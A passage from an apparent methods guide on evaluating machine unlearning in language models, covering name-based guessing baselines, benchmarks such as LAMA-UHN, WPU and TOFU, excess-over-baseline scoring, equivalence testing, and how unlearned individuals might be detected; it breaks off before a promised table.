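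These two sources are therefore better for checking a baseline than for supplying one. If the original model assigns "French" a probability of 80% for invented people with French names, and the figure from the statistics is 75%, the evaluator can be fairly comfortable with the baseline. If the figure from the statistics is 20%, the likely explanations are poorly chosen names, a table for the wrong country or a model with unusual associations, and the evaluator should find out which before using the baseline.

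## Writing questions that a name cannot answer

How much a correct answer proves depends largely on the question. Suppose a model has forgotten everything about five people with names like Jean Marais's and guesses "French" for each with a probability of 80%. If the guesses are independent, it has a 33% chance of getting all five right. For five people with names like Daniel Ceccaldi's, for which it guesses "French" with a probability of only 10%, the chance is 1 in 100,000.

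### Deleting the questions that names give away

After their quiz about the two actors, Poerner and colleagues built a test set called LAMA-UHN, where UHN stands for "unhelpful names". They started from LAMA, the collection of fill-in-the-blank facts on which BERT had done well, and removed questions in two steps.

The first step, the string-match filter, deletes a question if the answer appears in the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat." It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

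The second step, the name filter, detects subtler clues in questions about a person's language, nationality, place of birth or place of death. The researchers split each name at the spaces and had BERT complete a sentence about each part, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language". For other attributes, they replaced "language" with "country" or "city". They deleted the question if BERT's top three predictions for either part included the true answer.

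The table shows how both filters affect scores on questions from T-REx, the larger of the two parts of LAMA that the researchers used. Each score is the percentage of questions for which the smaller BERT model's top answer was correct.

| Attribute | Questions before | Questions after | Deleted | BERT's score before | BERT's score after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Language used | 969 | 361 | 63% | 65.0 | 37.7 |
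| Native language | 977 | 415 | 58% | 72.2 | 45.8 |
| Nationality | 966 | 423 | 56% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Place of death | 953 | 656 | 31% | 27.9 | 15.5 |
| Place of birth | 944 | 728 | 23% | 21.1 | 9.8 |

BERT's average over all question types fell from 29.2 to 22.3 after the string-match filter, and to 20.2 after the name filter. Most of the drop therefore came from removing questions that contained their own answers. But the name filter applied to only seven of the 44 question types, and the published scores imply that it lowered the average on those seven from 30.6 to 17.3.

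The name filter removed 560 questions about native language. BERT had answered about 92% of them correctly, compared with 46% of those that remained. For place of birth, it had answered about 59% of the removed questions correctly, compared with 10% of the rest. BERT may have known some of the removed facts, but it was right much more often on questions where a name could supply the answer.

The zeros for nationality are probably due to a badly written question. The blank in "Harumi Inoue is a ___ citizen" should be filled with "Japanese", but the expected answer is "Japan". An evaluator who saw only the score might conclude that BERT had learned nothing about nationality.

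### What the name filter misses

The questions that the filter removes depend on the model that supplies the associations. Poerner and colleagues also tested KnowBert and ERNIE, two versions of BERT with added information about people and things. Removing the questions that BERT could guess from a name lowered BERT's score on native language by 26 points, but KnowBert's by only one and ERNIE's by two. KnowBert and ERNIE may have stored the facts, or they may have made different guesses from names. KnowBert seems to have done some guessing, since in the quiz it answered "Italian" for Ceccaldi and "English" for Annick Alane. An evaluator should therefore rebuild the filter for each model, because a newer model may easily guess answers that BERT could not.

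Even a filter built for the right model misses cases. Saynova and colleagues widened the name filter to the top ten answers and added a check for answers that depend only on the prompt's wording. They replaced the name with "He" or "She" and looked for the same answer among the model's top ten. GPT-2 XL still gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects that none of the filters caught. Of these, 790 concerned birthplace or citizenship, such as "Quebec" for Adolphe Trudeau.

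A surname can even suggest a profession. GPT-2 XL associated the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy and Roch Chagnon with anthropology, possibly because it confused them with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon.

The filter also removes anyone whose first name or surname fits the answer, which includes many ordinary people and some of the best test cases. If BERT ranks French among its top three languages for "Daniel", the filter deletes the question about Daniel Ceccaldi, even though BERT answered "Italian" to that question. Testing the whole name with the actual question would be safer.

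Deleting questions that a name can answer makes more sense for testing knowledge than for judging unlearning. A developer who has agreed to make a model forget Jean Marais can't leave him out of the evaluation just because his name sounds French. The developer can instead ask a question about him that his name doesn't answer.

### Facts that a name does not reveal

When a developer tests an unlearning method before using it, the evaluator can choose which people the model should forget and include many whose names suggest the wrong answer. The questions must then avoid other clues. For example, "What is the native language of the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi?" gives away the answer by calling him French, even though his surname looks Italian.

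For a person whose name suits their background, the evaluator can choose an attribute unrelated to the name. A first name may help someone guess a birth year, because names go in and out of fashion, but it hardly helps with the day. For invented people, the evaluator can assign birthdays at random, which also suits tests that involve retraining the unlearned model. With 365 equally likely days, a guess has a 0.27% chance of being right. A model that is certain of the correct day scores 8.5 bits above the baseline, compared with at most 0.32 bits for Marais's native language.

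The original model may never have learned such facts about real people, in which case nobody can test whether it has forgotten them. For example, BERT gave the right date of birth for only 1.6% of 1,825 questions in LAMA.

Asking about a finer version of the same attribute is often a good compromise. The filters deleted 56% of the questions about nationality but only 23% of those about place of birth, which suggests that names reveal a city much less often than a country. A model can still guess the country from the name and answer with its capital, so the evaluator should prefer people born in smaller places.

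The evaluator should also compare the spelling of the surname and the place name. The Wikipedia page of the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi links to the town of Montevarchi. If a question asked which town his family came from and the answer was Montevarchi, his surname would be a strong clue. The string-match filter would miss it because it only checks whether the answer appears in the name, and here the surname appears in the answer.

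#### Asking for the name instead

An evaluator can also give the facts about a person and ask for the name. "Which engineer was born in Nantes on 3 March 1921?" contains no name to guess from, and a model that guesses a French name is very unlikely to guess Jean Morel.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* uses such reverse questions about events and public figures. Its test set, SUITE, covers 25 facts per topic with direct questions, reverse questions and indirect questions that leave out the topic's name. In one experiment on the Challenger disaster, after unlearning with a method called NPO, a small Llama model still revealed 16% of the facts when asked directly and 92% when asked in reverse.

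Some of that difference may come from guessing. The reverse questions all have the same answer, and some make it easy to guess. Anyone who knows a little about the shuttle programme can narrow the answer to "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" to Challenger or Columbia. A reverse question about a person should leave at least dozens of plausible answers.

SUITE also has 15 variants of each question, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it. This is a sensible way to find hidden knowledge, but it gives a model 15 chances to guess. If each guess had a 10% chance of being right, independently of the others, at least one would be right 79% of the time. Different wordings usually produce similar guesses, so the real figure should be lower. The name-only baseline still needs the same rule and the same 15 variants for each invented person.

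### Answer options that all suit the name

In multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matter as much as the right one. *PPU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in models that handle images and text, uses a language model to write the options. The instructions ask for the correct answer, two "incorrect but reasonable" ones from the same category, and either "I don't know" or "None of the above". The instructions do not require the options to suit the person's name.

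Suppose a question asks where Jean Morel was born and offers Nantes, Osaka and Lagos. All three are real cities, but a model can guess Nantes because the name is French. If the choices are Nantes, Rennes and Toulouse, the name is little help. The birthplaces of other people with similar names are a convenient source of wrong answers, as long as the towns are about equally well known, because a model choosing between Paris and two villages will probably pick Paris.

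The evaluator can check the options by asking the original model the same question about 50 invented people with French names. The options work if the model picks Nantes about a third of the time, but they need replacing if it picks Nantes 70% of the time.

This approach works poorly for native language. French, Breton and Occitan all fit a French name, but French would still be the best guess by far because almost everyone with such a name speaks it. For an attribute like this, the evaluator has to accept a high baseline from guessing or ask about something else.

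"I don't know" admits ignorance, while "None of the above" claims that all the other answers are wrong. Neither names a town, so a random guess among the specific answers in *PPU-Bench* has a one in three chance of being right, not one in four. The evaluator should count refusals separately and then compare the probabilities of the three towns.

Some researchers leave guessable answers to be dealt with at the scoring stage. In their test of CURE, the method that checks its own draft answers, Kim and colleagues gave the judge several rules for borderline cases. Under one rule, an answer is harmless if a model could reasonably write it from the question alone. Under another, it is a leak if any fact in it matches the correct answer. "French" for Jean Marais meets both conditions, so the verdict depends on which rule the judge applies. Evaluators can avoid this problem by dealing with guessable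 answers when they write the questions.

### Lucky guesses in a set of known facts

An unlearning test should cover only facts that the original model has learned. The usual way to find them is to keep the questions it answers correctly, but this also includes lucky guesses.

Liu and colleagues built WPU, their benchmark about little-known people, in this way:

1. They took people from Wikidata whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 2,000 views a month. Facts about celebrities appear in too many documents to remove without damaging the model.
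2. GPT-4 read each person's page and wrote up to 20 questions with short answers. Every question had to contain the person's full name.
3. A Llama 2 model answered the questions without seeing the page. The researchers kept a question if the response contained enough of the correct answer's wording, which meant a score above 0.7 on a measure called ROUGE.
4. They kept only people about whom the model had answered at least four questions correctly.

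The result was 476 questions about 100 people. If GPT-4 wrote the full 20 questions for everyone, the model got about three quarters of them wrong, even though these were the people who qualified. It evidently knew little about them, and the less a model knows, the larger the share of its correct answers that are guesses.

Suppose the model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses each of the others correctly with probability *g*. The share of guesses among its correct answers is then

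(1 − *k*)*g* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*).

If a model retains 20% of the facts and has a 5% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, 17% of its correct answers are guesses. If names raise that chance to 80%, the share of guesses rises to 76%.

Requiring four correct answers doesn't exclude people who are absent from the training data either. Suppose that four of the 20 questions about each person have a 70% chance each of being guessed correctly, and that the rest are impossible to guess. A model that was never trained on text about these people would get all four right for 24% of them. Those people would enter the benchmark with four "known" facts each, but an unlearning method would have nothing to remove.

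These figures are invented, but Saynova and colleagues found signs of the same problem in CounterFact. Of the 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, about 365 were about subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that the model was unlikely to have memorised the facts. The filters found a possible shortcut for 172 of these. WPU has no comparable check, and Liu and colleagues don't describe a test with names alone.

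Repeating a question doesn't rule out guesses based on a name. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim and colleagues treat a fact as memorised if the model gives it consistently over several attempts. This removes guesses that vary between attempts, but a model that links the name Jean with French may say "French" every time. They acknowledge that the criterion doesn't establish which document the model learned a fact from, and a model can guess from a name even if no document about the person exists.

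The mistake does more harm if the developer also trains on such questions. In the same study, the researchers used gradient ascent to make a model forget facts it had learned about 20 invented authors. After 60 steps, the average probability of the true answers about other authors had fallen from 99.5% to 66%. When the forget set also included an equal number of facts the model had never learned, that probability fell to 41%. Lucky guesses in a forget set might do similar damage, although the study didn't test this.

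#### Three questions from WPU

Liu and colleagues' paper gives three of the questions about people to forget, and they differ in how much the name helps.

The answer to "What position did Wilhelm Wattenbach hold at Berlin?" is "Professor of history". The name suggests a German and the mention of Berlin suggests a university, so a model could guess "professor of". That covers only two of the three words, or 0.67, just below the threshold. To pass, the model must also produce "history", which is a reasonable guess but far from certain.

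The answer to "What professions did Benedetto Varchi have?" is "Humanist, historian, poet". An old-fashioned Italian name might suggest a humanist, but the model must give all three words in that order. However, the scoring does not penalize extra words, so a model that lists a dozen professions could pass without knowing which were Varchi's.

The most doubtful question is "What was Dany Robin's birth name?" If the answer is "Danielle Robin", the surname is already in the question and "Dany" suggests the rest. The string-match filter would miss this clue too, since the full answer does not appear inside "Dany Robin".

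None of the three examples is about nationality or native language, so WPU may contain fewer easy guesses than LAMA, but three examples are too few to tell. A direct check would put all 476 questions to the same Llama 2 model, replacing the real names with invented ones of the same origin, and count how many answers still passed.

### Sorting the questions into three groups

The proposed procedure below combines these methods. It keeps the guessable questions but separates them from the rest. The evaluator should finish sorting the questions before testing the unlearned model, so that the results can't influence the groups.

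1. Ask the original model each question in several wordings, and drop the questions it does not answer correctly and consistently.
2. Replace the person's name with about 50 invented names of the same origin. The average probability of the true answer is the name-only baseline, *b*.
3. Repeat this with invented names from many different origins to get a second average, *c*, which shows how far the wording alone gives away the answer. If *c* is above about one third, rewrite the question.
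4. If *b* is at least twice *c*, call the question name-predictable. If *b* is at most half of *c*, call it counter-typical. Call the rest name-neutral, along with any question for which both averages are below 5%.

The factor of two is a matter of judgement. The exception for low probabilities covers cases like an open-ended question about which town someone was born in. A French name might raise the probability of Nantes from 0.1% to 0.4%, but Nantes would still not be a good guess.

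The groups apply to questions, not people. Jean Marais's native language is name-predictable, but his birthday is name-neutral.

| Group | Example | Correct answers expected after complete forgetting | Most useful for finding |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Name-predictable | Jean Marais's native language | About 80% | Over-suppression |
| Name-neutral | Jean Morel's birth town, from three that suit his name | About 33% | Retained facts about people with typical names |
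| Counter-typical | Daniel Ceccaldi's native language | About 10% | Retained facts that contradict the name |

Questions whose answers can be guessed from a name are worth keeping because scores on them can fall the furthest. A model that avoids answering "French" for Marais can see its score drop from 80% to zero, while avoiding it for Ceccaldi can lower the score by only ten points.

Each group needs its own score, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a test has 50 name-predictable questions, 30 name-neutral ones and 20 counter-typical ones. At the rates in the table, a model that has forgotten everything gets 40, 10 and 2 right, or 52 in total. Another model gets 14, 18 and 20 right, also 52 in total, but it has kept every counter-typical fact and avoids the answer the name suggests on most name-predictable questions.

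## Computing the excess and reaching a verdict

Once an evaluator has a baseline for each question, comparing it with the unlearned model takes one line of arithmetic. If the baseline gives the true answer a probability *b* and the unlearned model gives it *p*, then

excess over baseline = log₂(*p* / *b*) bits.

The excess is the surprise of the true answer under the baseline minus its surprise under the unlearned model. A positive excess means the unlearned model gives the true answer a higher probability than the name justifies, so it has probably kept something it learned about the person. An excess of zero means the name alone explains the answer. A negative excess means the model avoids an answer it would give about a stranger, which is over-suppression.

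The formula uses a ratio because a rise of two percentage points means little at 80% but triples a probability of 1%. But a ratio can make a very small probability look important, so the evaluator should report *p* as a measure of exposure next to the excess.

### Three invented people

The table compares the excess with plain accuracy for three people. The question about each person offers the same four languages as options. The last column is for an evaluator who counts any correct top answer as a failure to forget.

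| Person | Name | Baseline | Unlearned model | Excess | What the excess suggests | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| A | Typical | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.04 bits | Nothing beyond the name | Fail |
| B | Counter-typical | 0.10 | 0.60 | +2.6 bits | Knowledge remains | Fail |
| C | Typical | 0.80 | 0.10 | −3.0 bits | Over-suppression | Pass |

Accuracy gives the right verdict only for B. It fails A, even though the model answers about A almost exactly as it would about a stranger, and it passes C, even though C's answer is furthest from the baseline. A probability cut-off would not help, because any cut-off low enough to fail B at 60% would also fail A at 82%.

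As with Jean Marais, the baseline for a typical name is already so high that A's small excess cannot show that the model has forgotten. B is a better test. If the original model gave B's true answer a probability of 99%, B's excess was 3.3 bits before unlearning, which has removed only about a fifth of it.

For a single person, the evaluator also has to allow for how much strangers' scores vary. If the baseline comes from 50 invented people with similar names, a stranger has only a 1 in 51 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so a real person who does so probably isn't a stranger to the model. A probability of 82% would fall well inside the 60% to 93% range assumed earlier for French names, while C's 10% would fall far below it.

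### From one person to many

To judge a method, the evaluator computes the excess for each person and then averages. The evaluator pairs each answer with its own baseline because baselines differ so much between names. The baselines for A and B are 3 bits apart, and variation that large would easily hide a 0.3-bit shift in a comparison of two unpaired groups of probabilities.

If the average excess over 100 people is 0.05 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits, the standard error is 0.06 bits. This accounts for the choice of people but not for uncertainty in each name's baseline. An error of 2 percentage points shifts the excess by about 0.04 bits when the baseline is 80%, but by about 0.3 bits when it is 10%. Counter-typical people, whose baselines are low, therefore need baselines estimated from many more invented names.

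If the same 50 invented names supply the baseline for 100 French people, an error in that baseline moves all 100 results in the same direction, so averaging the results does not remove it. The evaluator can account for this with a bootstrap, which means resampling both the real people and the invented names with replacement, redoing the whole calculation, and repeating this a few thousand times. The spread of the results then includes the uncertainty from both samples.

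Averaging logarithms causes a further small bias. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 4% for one stranger and 16% for another, so the baseline is 10%. Their excesses are −1.32 and +0.68 bits, which average −0.32 although the model has no information about either person. The evaluator can correct this by computing the excess for the invented people in the same way and subtracting their average excess.

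### Showing that a difference is small

An ordinary significance test assumes that the true average excess is zero and looks for evidence against it. Suppose an evaluator tests only ten people and finds an average excess of 0.30 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.73. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes 0.7 bits, which would be a serious leak. A nonsignificant result therefore does not prove that there is no excess, and if it counted as a pass, a developer could pass more easily by testing fewer people.

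Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim of forgetting. Before looking at the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, such as ±0.25 bits, within which a difference would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests (TOST) then have to rule out an average below −0.25 and an average above +0.25. At the usual 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely inside the margin. The sample of ten people fails, but the earlier sample of 100 passes because its interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15. With the same spread, a sample of about 50 would have an 80% chance of passing if the true excess were zero.

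The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the result, because almost any result would pass if the margin could be widened afterward. The margin also has to be greater than zero. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) compared several unlearning methods with a retrained model and found that a strict test rejected every approximate method. Even with some tolerance, the test rejected models retrained on the same retain set with a different batch size and half as many training steps. The margin should at least cover the differences between reference models from separate training runs. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also includes a tolerance in its definition of equivalence to retraining.

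The kernel-test study also proposes testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. This avoids choosing a margin, but the test is easy to pass. If the original model gave B's true answer a probability of 99% and the unlearned model gives it 25%, the unlearned model's probability is 2.0 bits from the original's and 1.3 bits from the baseline. The unlearned model would pass, even though it still gives the answer two and a half times the probability that the name justifies.

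A failed equivalence test can also be misread as proof of a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether unlearning made language models write as they had before fine-tuning, with a margin of ±0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the comparisons passed, and the paper concludes that equivalence "is therefore rejected". That conclusion is reasonable for the plot structure of English texts, where the average fell from 0.98 to 0.79. But for the narrative voice of Dutch texts, the average fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, well inside the margin. That comparison may have failed just because the sample was small, so its verdict should be "undecided".

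The choice of comparison also matters, because equivalence supports a claim of forgetting only if the comparison is with the reference model or the baseline. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, used TOST to compare three ways of choosing which weights to change to make an image classifier forget a class. The three were equivalent to one another on CIFAR-10, but an attacker could still recover the forgotten class from the network's internal values about 52 percentage points more often than from a retrained model's.

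#### Margins for names that give the answer away

A single margin does not suit every question. For Jean Marais's native language, the model could reach a probability of 95% and still be only 0.25 bits above the baseline, so a margin of 0.25 bits would let a model pass with almost complete retention. A margin of 0.03 bits would be strict enough, but with the same spread as before, the test would need more than 3,000 people for a model to pass.

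The evaluator can avoid this by testing for retained knowledge only on the counter-typical and name-neutral questions and using the name-predictable ones to check for over-suppression.

### Errors that cancel, and people an average hides

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average excess, as they can in a count of correct answers. For example, 50 people like B, at +2.6 bits, and 43 like C, at −3.0 bits, have an average excess of about zero, although the model is wrong about all 93.

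The next table gives invented results for 312 people, with a margin of ±0.25 bits. The verdict is undecided if an interval crosses the edge of the margin.

| Group | People | Average excess | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Name-predictable | 100 | −0.60 | −0.78 to −0.42 | Over-suppression |
| Name-neutral | 100 | +0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | Equivalent to the baseline |
| Counter-typical | 100 | +0.90 | 0.65 to 1.15 | Knowledge remains |
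| Rarer name origins | 12 | +0.20 | −0.15 to 0.55 | Undecided |

The average over everyone is 0.12 bits, well inside the margin. Errors can also cancel within a group, so the evaluator should report how many people fall above the range for strangers and how many fall below it. The evaluator should also limit very negative values, for example by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, so that one answer with a probability near zero can't outweigh a hundred leaks.

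Results for people with rarer name origins should be reported separately because an overall average can hide them. If 950 people have an average excess of 0.02 bits and 50 people from a small linguistic minority have an average of 1.5 bits, the overall average is only 0.09 bits. The baselines for these 50 are also less certain, because the original model's training data covered fewer people with such names. If there are too few of them to reach a verdict, evaluators should state that in the report and not combine them with a larger group that passed.

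*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that rare data are harder to remove. The researchers fine-tuned language models on emails from the energy company Enron. The Houston area code 713 occurs 135,307 times in the full collection, while 484, for Allentown in Pennsylvania, occurs once. They changed only the area code in a random forget set of emails, replacing it with the rarest one, and repeated the training and unlearning, so any difference in the results had to come from the area code.

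PrivLeak uses a membership inference attack to try to tell the forgotten emails from emails the model was not trained on. The attack's AUC is the chance that it ranks a forgotten email above an unseen one, so an AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

A positive value indicates incomplete forgetting and a negative one over-forgetting, much like the sign of the excess. The table gives the results for GPT-2 with an attack based on the least likely words in each email.

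| Model | Random emails | Same emails with the rarest area code | Real emails with rare area codes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| After SCRUB, a method with a retention loss | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |

In most of the tests, leakage was at least 20% higher for the rare data. Much of that gap existed before unlearning, so the models seem to have memorised the rare emails more strongly. "Minority" here means any rare value, including an email domain or the year of a court judgment. The study did not vary the origin of names, so applying the result to names is an inference.

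The results for Llama 2 show why the sign matters. With training on random words, the same attack gave −0.123 for random emails and +0.012 for emails with rare area codes. The method over-forgot the random emails but came close to the retrained model on those with rare area codes. Wei, Li and colleagues recommend reporting the largest absolute value among the three sets, which stops positive and negative values from cancelling out but loses the sign. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) goes further towards the worst case by auditing the individual training texts most vulnerable to attack. For names, the equivalent would be listing the people with the largest positive excess, since each of them has the same right to erasure as the average person.

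### What TOFU's forget quality measures

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, has its own way of comparing an unlearned model with a reference model. For each question *q*, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the true answer and write five wrong answers in the same format. The truth ratio is

average of *P*(wrong answer | *q*)^(1/length) / *P*(paraphrased true answer | *q*)^(1/length),

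where length is the number of tokens. A low ratio means that the model prefers the truth. The paraphrase matters because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the training answer unusually likely.

The evaluator computes the truth ratio for every question in the forget set with both the unlearned model and the reference model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two models' cumulative curves, the same distance *S* that Miao and colleagues use. Forget quality is the test's *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 counts as good forgetting, and a value below 0.05 counts as a detectable difference. For a Llama 2 model that had learned all the authors, the *p*-value on the largest forget set was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

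This comparison cancels much of the effect of guessing from the name. If the name Hsiao Yun-Hwa suggests Taiwan to both models, the guess lowers both truth ratios. The truth ratio alone doesn't correct for this. For A, a model that had only the name would have a ratio of 0.08, which looks like knowledge. Yoon and colleagues make a related point about RWKU, the benchmark of real people. It has no retrained model, so its scores measure how well a method suppresses knowledge, not how close the result comes to a retrained model.

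Forget quality still misses several things that matter for names. One is which question each score came from, because the test pools the scores. Suppose the forget set has 100 people like A and 100 like B, and the reference model has a truth ratio of 0.08 for the first group and 3 for the second. An unlearned model that avoids every typical answer and keeps every counter-typical fact could have 3 for the first group and 0.08 for the second. The pooled scores would be identical, so the *p*-value would be 1. Maini and colleagues rejected paired tests because they compare averages and would overlook differences in the shape of the distribution. That concern is reasonable, but without pairing, the test can't show whose answer changed.

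Adjusting for length also dilutes the evidence. In a ten-token sentence such as "Her primary literary genre is historical fiction", most of the tokens are easy to predict. If only one of the ten carries the fact, a difference of 3 bits on that token becomes 0.3 bits in the score. Computing the excess only on the decisive words avoids this.

The verdict also depends on sample size. A gap of 0.15 between the curves gives a *p*-value of about 0.8 with 40 questions per model and about 0.0002 with 400, so the same imperfection passes easily on TOFU's smallest forget set and fails on its largest. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports this pattern in practice: every method's *p*-value fell when the forget set became five times larger. It also reports a method that passed on the smallest set with a *p*-value of 0.58 even though the model had collapsed,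 scoring half as high for coherence as the paper's own method. An equivalence test on *S*, with a margin chosen in advance, would at least stop small samples from making the test easier to pass.

#### Low scores with the fact still there

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of misleading scores on TOFU. In one, a small Llama model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always" after it had undergone gradient ascent. The probability of the true answer, its overlap with the response and an inverted truth ratio were all zero, which counts as perfect forgetting.

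In the other example, the question is which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, and the true answer is English. After unlearning with NPO, the probability of the original sentence had dropped from 98% to 6%, but the model still produced "She mainly writes in English." A guess from her name would probably be Chinese, so this looks like retained knowledge. But a model fine-tuned on English text about authors might guess English for anyone. A reference model's answer to the same question would settle it.

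Li and colleagues attribute such results to a "squeezing effect". Probabilities must add up to one, so when training makes one wording less likely, others become more likely, and the most likely of these often mean the same thing. They propose also suppressing the model's own most confident answers. This should work against paraphrases, but it is risky for names. For a man called Jean, the model's most confident answer may be "French" whether or not it has retained anything about him, and suppressing that answer would turn A into C.

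### The case against fixed reference answers

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, object to judging a model by a fixed list of answers. They used gradient ascent to make a Llama 3.1 model forget 1% of TOFU and reported forget quality as a logarithm, so that 0 is perfect. The score rose from −20.73 to −5.03 when they used paraphrased answers, an apparent improvement, but fell to −31.05 when they used the original training answers. The model still reproduced some of those original answers word for word.

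The paper calls these base-10 logarithms, but natural logarithms would fit better, because the smallest possible *p*-value with 40 questions per model is about 10⁻²³. On either scale, −5.03 corresponds to a *p*-value below the 0.05 threshold, so the official test did reject this model. The criticism applies to reading a higher score as partial success.

Their replacement, FADE, drops the list. Both models write their own answers to each question, 100 per model in the experiments, and the evaluator checks how likely each model finds the other's answers. With *p*\* for the reference model and *p*ᵤ for the unlearned model,

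FADE = average of log(*p*\*/*p*ᵤ) over the reference model's answers + average of log(*p*ᵤ/*p*\*) over the unlearned model's answers.

A FADE score of zero means the two models answer alike. Sampling error can make either average negative, so the researchers add their absolute values, which also stops errors from cancelling. They estimate the noise by computing FADE between reference models trained with different random seeds.

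None of the five methods tested on TOFU came near that noise level. Two of them, gradient ascent with and without a retention loss, moved further from the reference model as unlearning went on. The same happened with image generators. Before unlearning, a model's FADE score for the style of Monet was 84. A method that hid the style from a classifier in 99% of images raised it to 335, while two retrained models differed by only 0.27.

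FADE's main advantage here is that it would penalise a model for suppressing a name-based guess too much. If Jean Morel's baseline is 80% French and the unlearned model gives each of the four languages equal odds, the score is about 2 bits, even though the model no longer reveals anything about him.

One of Cho and colleagues' examples contains a name-based guess. They asked three reference models that had learned nothing about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" If the published scores are natural logarithms, the models gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of 15%, 41% and 18%. The profession is wrong, but Taipei is her birthplace in TOFU, and her name is the only clue to the city in the question.

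The same example shows why one reference model may not be enough. One of the three gave "a professional videographer" 30%, another 6% and the third 0.2%, a difference of 7.5 bits between two models that were equally ignorant. (The list contains the first model's ten likeliest answers, which exaggerates the difference.)

FADE requires a reference model, and it measures every difference in the answers, including style. It also does not show which way a model has gone wrong. After one model was trained with a preference method called DPO, its most likely answers about Hsiao's father included both a refusal and the true profession, while the guess, a dermatologist in Taipei, had become extremely unlikely. FADE would correctly give this model a poor score, but an evaluator needs the signed excess to see that it had lost the guess and kept the fact.

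### How a deletion can give itself away

Unlearning can leave traces even when the unlearned facts are hard to extract. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to tell original models from versions that had unlearned hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. They tested four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. RMU scrambles a model's internal values on the unlearned topic.

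NPO was easy to detect. For the smallest model, the classifier was right 99–100% of the time from written responses alone, including responses to unrelated questions. RMU was harder to detect. On unrelated general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 54% for the smallest model, barely above the 50% expected by chance, but 96% for the largest. On questions about the forgotten topic, accuracy was 91% even for the smallest model. Detection was almost perfect when the classifier used internal values.

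Revealing that a model has unlearned something is less harmful than revealing what it unlearned. In a further test, the researchers used changes in entropy and related measures to decide whether a particular question belonged to the forgotten topic, and were right more than 70% of the time. This is closer to the danger for a person whose information is removed, but the forget set held thousands of questions about hazardous subjects, and the removal of one biography might be much harder to detect.

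Mou, Deepak and colleagues studied such small removals in *FUMA*. They made Llama 2 models forget a single question about a real or invented person, then tried to identify that question among five candidates. GPT-4, given the models' responses, chose correctly 22.5% of the time, against 20% by chance. The best attack with access to the weights was right 99% of the time. It compared the small set of weights added for unlearning with the rest of the model, so merging the added weights into the model might weaken the attack. Publishing an unlearned model's weights therefore seems riskier than offering the model through a chat service, at least when it still gives plausible answers after unlearning.

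Access to an earlier version of the model also helps an attacker. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* describes an attack in which someone queries a model before and after unlearning to infer whether a particular text was removed. If a company replaces its chatbot with an unlearned version, anyone who saved the old responses could try this.

Over-suppression makes an unlearned person even easier to find, because an outsider needs neither the weights nor the earlier model. Suppose the outsider asks for C's native language ten times and requires a one-word answer. For a stranger with a name like C's, the model says "French" 80% of the time, so the chance of getting that answer at most once in ten attempts is about 4 in a million. Even for a name that justifies only 60%, the chance is below 2 in 1,000. For C, the model says "French" 10% of the time, so the chance is 74%. The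 outsider can run the same questions on a long list of Frenchmen and pick out the few whose names no longer seem to affect the answer.

As in the LEMUR example, the missing answer may also reveal the fact. But a model may also avoid "French" because it has retained the fact that this particular Jean speaks Italian, and this explanation should be ruled out first. In that case the model should give Italian a high probability, whereas C might spread its remaining probability over several languages or refuse to answer.

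A developer can run this check before release by mixing the people who asked for erasure with invented people with similar names, then ranking everyone by the model's answers. If the people who asked for erasure cluster at either end of the list, an outsider could find them the same way.

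## Repeating the comparison under harder tests

One answer to one question is a weak test. An unlearned model might answer "Italian" when asked about Daniel Ceccaldi while still giving French a probability of 40%, four times what his name justifies. It might also give the right answer again after a little more training, or reveal it through related facts about him. Evaluators therefore make the test harder by sampling many answers, training the model further or collecting related facts.

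A harder test makes a correct answer more likely from any model, including one that never learned the fact. Sampling ten answers gives a model ten guesses, and further training on text about French actors can make "French" a likelier answer about anyone. The evaluator therefore has to repeat every harder test on a control, which is the reference model or, if there isn't one, a set of invented people with similar names. Only the unlearned model's excess over the control's baseline on the same test is evidence of retained knowledge.

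The table applies this rule to four tests. It is a proposal, because the studies below used only some of these controls.

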